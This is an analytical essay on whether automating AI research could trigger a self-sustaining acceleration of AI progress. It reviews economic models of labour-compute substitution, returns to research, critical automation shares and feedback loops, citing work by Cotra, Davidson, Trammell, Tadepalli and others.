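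Inferring labour speed from progress is somewhat tighter because it skips the step that depends on σ. Cotra (2026) made this inference in November 2026 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starting from METR's measurement that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because researchers contribute only the software part, she reasoned that software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. The factor is 2.5 if software accounts for two thirds of overall progress and 3 if it accounts for half. She then widened the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it were uncertain.

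To convert the software speed-up into a labour speed-up, Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, giving each an exponent of 0.5. The labour speed-up is then between 4 and 9, the square of the software speed-up.

She thinks the figure has to be higher by now, perhaps ten. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work to find. Before AI contributed much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips, and progress kept a steady pace. Sustaining twice that pace requires research labour to grow faster. Since hiring continues at about the old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Greenblatt deliberately leaves this effect out of the formula, because it describes progress at a single moment.

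Cotra uses "ten times" to mean a serial speed-up, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it however many people it hired. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90% of the work at σ = 0, or at least 68% at σ = 0.5.

Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and the main reason to agree is that it depends heavily on the labour exponent. With an exponent of 0.7, her range of 2 to 3 for software would imply labour only 2.7 to 4.8 times as fast. With 0.3, it would imply labour 10 to 39 times as fast. She notes that ten is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the staff figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence about the exponent.

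### Can researchers make up for scarce compute?

Greenblatt and Cotra both use a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is one. This elasticity is separate from σ, which describes substitution between research tasks, but it works the same way. If it is below one, scarce compute caps software progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes much further and treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. The labour exponent is then zero, so the automated share makes no difference. The paper adopts this assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the model simple.

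Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what companies bought. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is close to zero if a company needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, and higher the more easily the company can replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and compute. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, in various years between 2014 and 2024.

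In the baseline specification, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute, and limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. But this specification assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful however large the company's best models are. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, each test needs more compute as models grow. The other specification therefore replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

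The two answers come from the same data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and wages shrank as a share of spending, which suggests that companies were substituting compute for people. But the price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and experiments still took a larger share of spending, so companies evidently couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate cited earlier, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, implies that research compute was nine times training compute. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a trend in it would bias both results. The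 near-frontier estimate is more vulnerable to this bias, since a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different samples and price measures. The near-frontier elasticity stayed near or below zero. The baseline elasticity was mostly between 1.5 and 2.8, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a value below one implies a ceiling on how much software progress can speed up. If labour and compute have equal weight, software progress could still become more than 300 times as fast.

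So the disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed for this reason. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve the extrapolation. AI might help improve it in a way that Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't capture. If a company learns to draw the same conclusion from an experiment a tenth of the size, it can run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

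### How low is the ceiling?

Sceptics often borrow an elasticity from elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI, for example, cited an estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that software-driven acceleration would fizzle out early at that value. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, worked out what such numbers imply if compute stays fixed, labour and compute start with equal weight, and labour becomes unlimited:

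| Elasticity between labour and compute | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because with the same chips, abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run smaller ones, and optimise every part of the software. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The studies behind the lower figures typically cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI could also supply smarter and faster ones.

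Davidson's reply to the near-frontier argument is stronger, because it uses the history of AI itself. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. If progress depended on those experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But researchers may have made up for the shortage in ways that will eventually run out.

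Davidson also argues that elasticities anywhere in his range give similar results until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This holds for the speed-ups in Cotra's estimate, but less so for larger ones. With labour five times as fast, Davidson's equation gives software progress 2.1 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 2.2 times as fast at an elasticity of one. With labour a thousand times as fast, progress is 10 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 32 times as fast at the higher one. The exact elasticity therefore matters little for interpreting a doubling of progress in 2026, but a great deal for forecasting progress after full automation.

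Greenblatt, commenting on Davidson's essay, objected to how people apply these ceilings. He imagined a world with today's chips in which one slow-thinking man, Bob, does all the AI research. Bob could apply the same low elasticity to his own starting point and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only about four times as fast. Real AI companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The ceiling depends on which input is scarce at the start, and a formula that sets both inputs to one today assumes that they are in balance. Greenblatt doubts that they are, since experiment compute has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and the human labour behind frontier research by three or four. His argument undermines the particular numbers in the table, but it doesn't show that compute is plentiful, because an imbalance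 could also mean that compute is already the scarcer input.

Evidence from inside the companies conflicts on that point. When Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine abundant AI labour, most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for compute, so extra labour would not produce enormous speed-ups. But METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no evidence in November 2026 that experiment compute, training compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They were not confident in this, as their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times while they collected information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The two findings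 can both be true if researchers would like more compute but still get a lot done without it.

### The slow corporations

A thought experiment about slow corporations considers the effect of giving an AI company less labour but the same compute. NormalCorp resembles a near-future AI company and has about 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has a fifth of the staff, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only a week to work, but it can use as much total compute in that week as NormalCorp uses in a year. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, all as good as the best humans, and they think 50 times as fast.

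Most people expect SlowCorp to get little done. The proponents guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of the time or less. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is about the same size as the one from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be that much slower should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to make software progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the proponents' best guess is 20 times. Someone who expects compute to hold AutomatedCorp back has to explain why labour matters much more below its present level than above it.

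Greenblatt's formula gives a similar result, though here it is used outside the range he vouches for. Labour that is 50 times as fast makes software progress 8.6 times as fast. If there are also 50 times as many workers, but duplicated effort makes them worth only a further fivefold gain in speed, software progress becomes about 21 times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the initial speed-up from full automation lower, between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

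The main objection is that SlowCorp does badly because its methods don't suit its resources. It has 625,000 top-end chips per researcher but uses methods developed for a completely different mix of labour and compute. It can't complete a normal pretraining run, which takes longer than the week it has. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world that had always had this mix, where training runs finished in a day and software handled most of the tuning. That company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much, so the intuition is much less convincing.

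This objection also applies to AutomatedCorp, which would start with methods designed for a different mix, built around a few thousand people, and would need time to reorganise. Davidson makes a similar point about factories, where a sudden influx of workers helps little until managers rearrange the equipment. He expects fast-thinking AI to reorganise research in days or weeks. If he is right, the speed-up would be greater after a month than on the first day.

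Another objection is that the current balance between labour and chips may be special. Companies choose how much to spend on each, so one might expect them to operate near the point where both matter equally, and beyond that point extra labour is worth less and less. Proponents reply that companies have coped with enormous changes in compute since 2012, and that money can't buy employees who think 50 times as fast. They also imagine researchers who are 50 times slower than humans but have the same chips, and who could wrongly claim that their own level of labour was the special one.

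Other critics accept the comparison but dispute the size of AutomatedCorp's advantage. They argue that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and that the difficulty of assigning work could grow faster than the number of groups. One critic therefore considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one.

### Work that more researchers cannot divide

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, generalizes the worry about duplicated effort. He points out that standard growth models include diminishing returns to extra researchers but still let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. He finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because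 they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

He adds an input he calls parallelisation technology, which is anything that lets people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams are one example, and a simulator that lets engineers test many factory changes at once would be another. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or parallelisation technology, then limits useful research effort. In human science, researchers have usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse that by adding researchers faster than anyone can organise them.

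After full automation, the outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with growth in the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of explosive growth still hold. If it improves faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers grows, explosive growth still occurs, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Historical data on algorithmic progress can't distinguish these cases because the data come from a period when researchers were the scarce input.

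Trammell sees two obstacles to parallel work in AI research. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate so that they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI should have an advantage in coordination, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share logs and code immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large but finite jump in the number of agents that can usefully work together. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, which makes them less useful than the same number of people with different ideas.

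The argument applies most directly to the number of AI researchers. Trammell acknowledges that models that think faster or choose experiments better can accelerate progress without better coordination. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments themselves. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each new model and spends three of them on the main training run. If AI made all the other work instantaneous, new models would arrive only twice as often. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. They add that companies can improve one model repeatedly after its main training, and that more efficient algorithms need less training to reach a given capability. They found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

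In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. He shows that capabilities can approach infinity at a finite date, as they do in some models of an intelligence explosion, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, each new model could still be a much greater advance than the last, and growth could be faster than exponential.

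Hardly anyone has measured the limits on parallel work, so Trammell doesn't claim that they will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The experimenters could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

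## At what share would the acceleration sustain itself?

If AI makes research four times as fast and then stops improving, progress speeds up but later slows down again, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The acceleration sustains itself only if each round of improvements adds more than enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty. Whether this happens depends on the share of research that AI does, whether that share keeps rising, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

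### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to explain how growing research capacity competes with rising research difficulty. In the model, AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips.

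Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. Two AI researchers need three months to write six papers, and four need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time. Now suppose the first doubling takes two months, and each later doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, which adds up to infinitely many doublings in eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

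The outcome changes when each doubling of software efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson describe how quickly doublings get harder with the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. In the two examples, r is about 0.63 and 1.7. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so growth is exponential.

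Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below one. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

Ord defines r differently, as the exponent on A in an equation for the growth of A. Under both definitions, growth is faster than exponential when r is above one, but the values differ. For example, an r of 1.2 in Eth and Davidson's sense could be an r of 1.1 in Ord's. In another of Ord's equations, A grows in proportion to A × log(A), so progress keeps speeding up but doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

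Eth and Davidson estimate r from the period when people did the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For image recognition, they cite an Epoch AI analysis that measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

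They then adjust these figures by judgement. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and new capabilities, each of which could plausibly double r. This brings their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, so researchers could run more experiments each year and pick the easy improvements at each new scale. They therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power is fixed.

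So a correction that nobody has measured moved the estimate from mostly above one to both sides of it. The value of r must also eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson therefore think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while r is still high.

### The simplest threshold

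The toy model assumes that AI does all the research. The simplest way to include people is to combine AI labour and human labour as a weighted product:

research effort = AI labour^f × human labour^(1−f)

Suppose the number of people and chips is fixed, so AI labour grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software. When software doubles, research effort becomes 2^f times as large. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

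2^(1/r) / 2^f = 2^(1/r − f)

The doublings get shorter if the automated share, f, is greater than 1/r. If r is 2, progress accelerates once f exceeds 50%. If r is 1.2, f has to exceed 83%. If r is below one, the doublings get longer even with full automation.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of r. The next table converts some of them into critical shares.

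| Basis of the estimate | r (range) | Critical share | Critical share across the range of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 53% | 31% to 93% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 79% | 48% to none |
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | none | 89% to none |
| Efficiency of running models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 93% | 40% to none |

The last row, Tadepalli's own estimate, is arguably the most relevant, because the amount of AI labour a company gets from its chips depends on how efficiently models run, while the estimates for language models and computer vision concern how efficiently they train. But only the computer chess row has a narrow range, with a critical share of 89% or higher, if one exists. Each of the other rows covers more than half of the possible range.

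A threshold this uncertain is hard to use, and crossing it changes the pace of progress only slowly. Suppose r is 1.2 and software takes six months to double. At a share of 80%, f × r is 0.96, so each doubling takes 2.3% longer than the last. At 85%, f × r is 1.02, and each doubling takes 1.2% less time. The tenth doubling, about five years later, takes 7.4 months at a share of 80% and 5.4 months at 85%. Five percentage points are well within the error of any existing measure of the automated share. Even if the share could be measured exactly, it would take years to see whether progress was slowing or accelerating.

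In this formula, f is a weight in production, not a share of hours. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, the weight of each input equals its share of spending. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a researcher and $250,000 on running her agents. The weight of AI labour is then 20%, even if the agents have taken over 70% of the hours she used to work.

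With a true weighted product, spending on each task would stay proportional to the task's importance however cheap AI became, so this gap couldn't arise. AI doing a large part of the work for a small part of the budget suggests an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one. The weight then changes as AI improves, so the 1/r rule holds only for the moment at which it is calculated.

### Why a fixed share stalls

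Suppose a company's AI can do 90% of research tasks, people do the rest, and σ is 0.5. The company starts with nine times as much AI labour as human labour, so every task gets the same amount of work. In Tadepalli's model, the weight of AI labour is then 90%. If r is 1.2, this is above the critical 83%, so progress accelerates.

As the software improves, AI labour grows but the people doing the last tenth of the tasks don't get faster, so additional AI labour becomes less valuable and its weight falls. The acceleration ends when that weight drops below 83%, which happens once AI labour has grown by a factor of 1.8. If r is 2, the acceleration lasts until AI labour has grown ninefold.

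The same happens at any fixed share below 100%. With σ = 0.5 and 90% automation, research labour can be at most 100 times as fast as without AI. Near this limit, research effort hardly grows, while each improvement still takes more work than the last. A share of 99% delays this slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

The acceleration can sustain itself only if the ceiling on research labour keeps rising. Tadepalli derives that the ceiling must at least double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. At σ = 0.5, the share of tasks that only people can do must then shrink by about 29% with each doubling of effort, for example from 10% to 7.1%, then to 5% and 3.5%. At σ = 0, it must halve each time. The company never has to reach full automation, but the human-only share has to keep approaching zero. A company that has automated 80% of tasks could therefore be in a self-sustaining acceleration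 if its human-only share is shrinking quickly, while a company stuck at 95% could not.

A rising share isn't sufficient either. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the amount of AI labour stays the same. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. The returns to efficiency must therefore also exceed one, which is the toy model's r > 1 condition applied to the efficiency of running AI.

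To estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power.

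On these figures, each doubling of research effort shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. At his preferred σ of 0.61, a factor of 1.3 would be enough. The returns to efficiency, at 1.07, barely meet their condition. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. He warns that the 49% only reflects the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an explosion.

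The estimate for the human-only share looks too optimistic. If people did half of AI research today, the same figures would imply that they did only about 4% of it a year from now, provided training compute also kept growing. The task lengths come from a benchmark rather than records of how researchers spend their time, and tasks such as deciding what a team should work on may not have a measurable length. Short tasks can also be hard because they require judgement. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, which could limit progress even if both conditions were met.

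### What past automation suggests

Economic history offers a test of whether the level of automation matters more than its growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide US economic growth into the parts that came from better machines, better workers, and moving tasks from workers to machines. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones whose formula for research speed appeared earlier.) They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below one, since output can't rise far above what the scarcest task allows.

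In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so it gains nothing at the moment of the switch. It benefits afterwards, because machines get better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at their actual rate, the model implies that 87% of productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines would have contributed little on a fixed set of tasks, because the tasks still done by people would have limited overall growth.

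This strongly supports the theoretical point, but the number is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had no records of which tasks firms automated in each year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement heroic. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave a month before the draft, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

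They also simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) likewise argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

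These dates don't carry over to AI research, because software companies can change how they work much faster than an economy that includes hospitals and building sites. But the mechanism is the same, and it explains how automation can reinforce itself for decades without producing anything like an explosion.

### Loops that run through the wider economy

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. But if AI raises a company's revenue, the company can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI and raise its revenue again. A narrower definition of self-sustaining acceleration leaves out this feedback, but it is already happening.

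Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to their model. In the simplest version, acceleration requires the strengths of three channels to add up to more than one. The first is the core loop, in which better AI improves algorithms. In the second, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more training compute and data. In the third, that revenue buys more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. With invented strengths of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2, the total is 1.05, so progress would accelerate even though the core loop alone would be too weak to sustain acceleration.

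This condition is a special case of a result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), which studies networks of research fields and industries that improve one another. Such a network can be described by a matrix whose entries measure how strongly growth in one input speeds up the accumulation of another. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, and growth accelerates if it exceeds one.

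The 13% threshold is much lower than the critical shares above, but it refers to the share of tasks automated across the whole economy, and it depends on assumptions about how the sectors affect one another. A company that automates 13% of its AI research isn't necessarily about to set off an explosion. A threshold for the whole economy can be low because many feedback loops contribute to it, including ones in which AI improves chips or finances their production. The loops involving chips are also slower, since factories and power plants take longer to build than software.

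### Is the loop strong enough now?

Researchers can calculate whether the loop sustains itself without knowing the automated share, if they can measure how strongly each step responds to the one before. Cunningham and colleagues multiply these responses (elasticities) along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of loops that start from the same place.

For the core loop, they write the condition as

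return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so the paper sets the return to one, which is equivalent to r = 1 for training efficiency.

The Epoch Capabilities Index serves as the measure of capability. A tenfold increase in efficiency adds 15 points, so multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5. The product therefore exceeds one if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

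To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no uplift at the start, and they use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey for the end. That works out to about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required research to become almost 12 times as productive.

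They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. I think this is the most useful calculation of its kind so far, but its answer depends heavily on the return to research, since a higher return lowers the threshold in proportion. At a return of 1.89, the estimate for language models, the threshold is about 8% per point. If efficiency in the whole training process has grown tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, the threshold is about 7%. The observed 9% would be enough in both cases.

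But 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to labour. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold labour speed-up multiplies research effort by 2.1, or less than 5% per point. The loop would then sustain itself only if the return to research were above 3, at the top of the range for language models. On balance, the evidence for the period up to mid-2026 favours their conclusion.

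It is weaker evidence about the end of the year. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of about 12, three times the earlier figure. If both numbers were accurate and measured the same thing, labour's contribution alone would have passed the 15% threshold as long as the company's models gained fewer than about four points in between. Neither number is reliable enough to settle this. But a recent increase can easily be missed in an average over 16 points, and the loop depends on the response to the next point, not the average response to past ones.

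Cunningham and colleagues' model offers another way to calculate a critical share. They suggest that the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older estimates put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. With a return to research of one, the higher value gives a critical share of 51% of research spending. The lower value gives 103%, so no share would be enough. These results fit the 1/r rule, with an effective r between about 1 and 2. Companies publish almost nothing about this share of spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

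### Acceleration in the wrong things

The condition can hold for one kind of progress but not another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient, where gains are easy to verify, but improve little at tasks for which good data are scarce. Algorithms would then improve ever faster while the AI's value to a hospital or a law firm rose at the usual rate.

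In that case, a forecaster who looked only at the automated share of AI research would expect far more change in the world than occurred. But the separation may not last, because an AI that searches only for better benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very little data, which would also help with broad tasks.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of algorithmic progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power. Another tenfold improvement reduces this only to 50.5%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other step. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. If the code running on the chips already achieves 50% of the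 possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

METR found something similar in an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Because the easy improvements come first, a high success rate on optimisation tasks could overstate the strength of the loop. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it doesn't show where newer models would stop.

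### Crossing the threshold without noticing

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. The effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of models to the next if this number is above one, and dies out if it is below one.

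Burtsev notes that his condition is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues, but he replaces the automated share with "operational closure", the fraction of AI's potential contribution that gets through testing and review into the next model. Closure can be high while many people still take part, if they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. It can also be low in a highly automated company. If agents write thousands of promising changes that nobody has time to check, the automated share rises but the next model hardly benefits.

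In his basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress therefore doesn't establish whether the loop sustains itself. Just above the threshold, the effect grows too slowly to distinguish from ordinary acceleration, as in the example with shares of 80% and 85%.

The time between model generations also limits the acceleration. However fast research becomes, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a new model every six months, the effect would take almost two years to double. The reproduction number also falls again as researchers use up the improvements that a given approach allows, so the self-sustaining phase may be temporary.

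Burtsev's most distinctive result is that several companies together could sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies generates 0.7 times as much further improvement at that company and 0.4 times as much at the other, which copies it or hires the people behind it. Each company's own reproduction number is only 0.7, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration. The 0.7 and 0.4 are invented, and Burtsev doesn't estimate the real values. But if ideas spread this easily, even a perfect measurement of the loop inside every company could miss a self-sustaining acceleration across the industry.

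## How far do forecasts move when the assumed automation changes?

Anyone forecasting when AI will fully automate AI research has to assume how much AI will speed up that research before then. Suppose the remaining work would take four years without AI's help. It would take two years if AI doubled the average pace, but three years and four months if AI raised it by only 20%. Forecasters have revised this assumption several times since 2023, and their dates have moved by years as a result.

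### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The tasks come from the whole economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they prioritised it. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

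Davidson estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do everything, and how fast effective compute grows. His best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, and a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years.

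A fuller simulation that includes more of the obstacles to human investment lengthens this to 12 years. When Davidson also models partial automation, with AI taking over research and other work as it improves, the time falls to five years.

With inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, the median run took 2.9 years, but a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years. Research probably reaches the 20% mark before the wider economy does, when there is less automation to speed up what follows.

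Davidson's median run reached full automation in 2043. Most forecasters who use such models now expect it much sooner, largely because compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. If effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, as in the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected, it would cross his gap in about three and a half years without help from AI, instead of the original eight. Automation produces about as large a reduction in his simulation.

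### A gradual rise instead of a sudden one

In August 2025, Forethought published an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of how much AI progress would speed up once AI had taken over all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Here, a year of progress means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress.

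The result depends mainly on three inputs: the initial speed-up from full automation (median 8), the returns parameter r (median 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits (another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude). The model lowers r steadily as software approaches those limits. With the median inputs, r falls below one once software has improved about 70-fold, and progress slows from then on.

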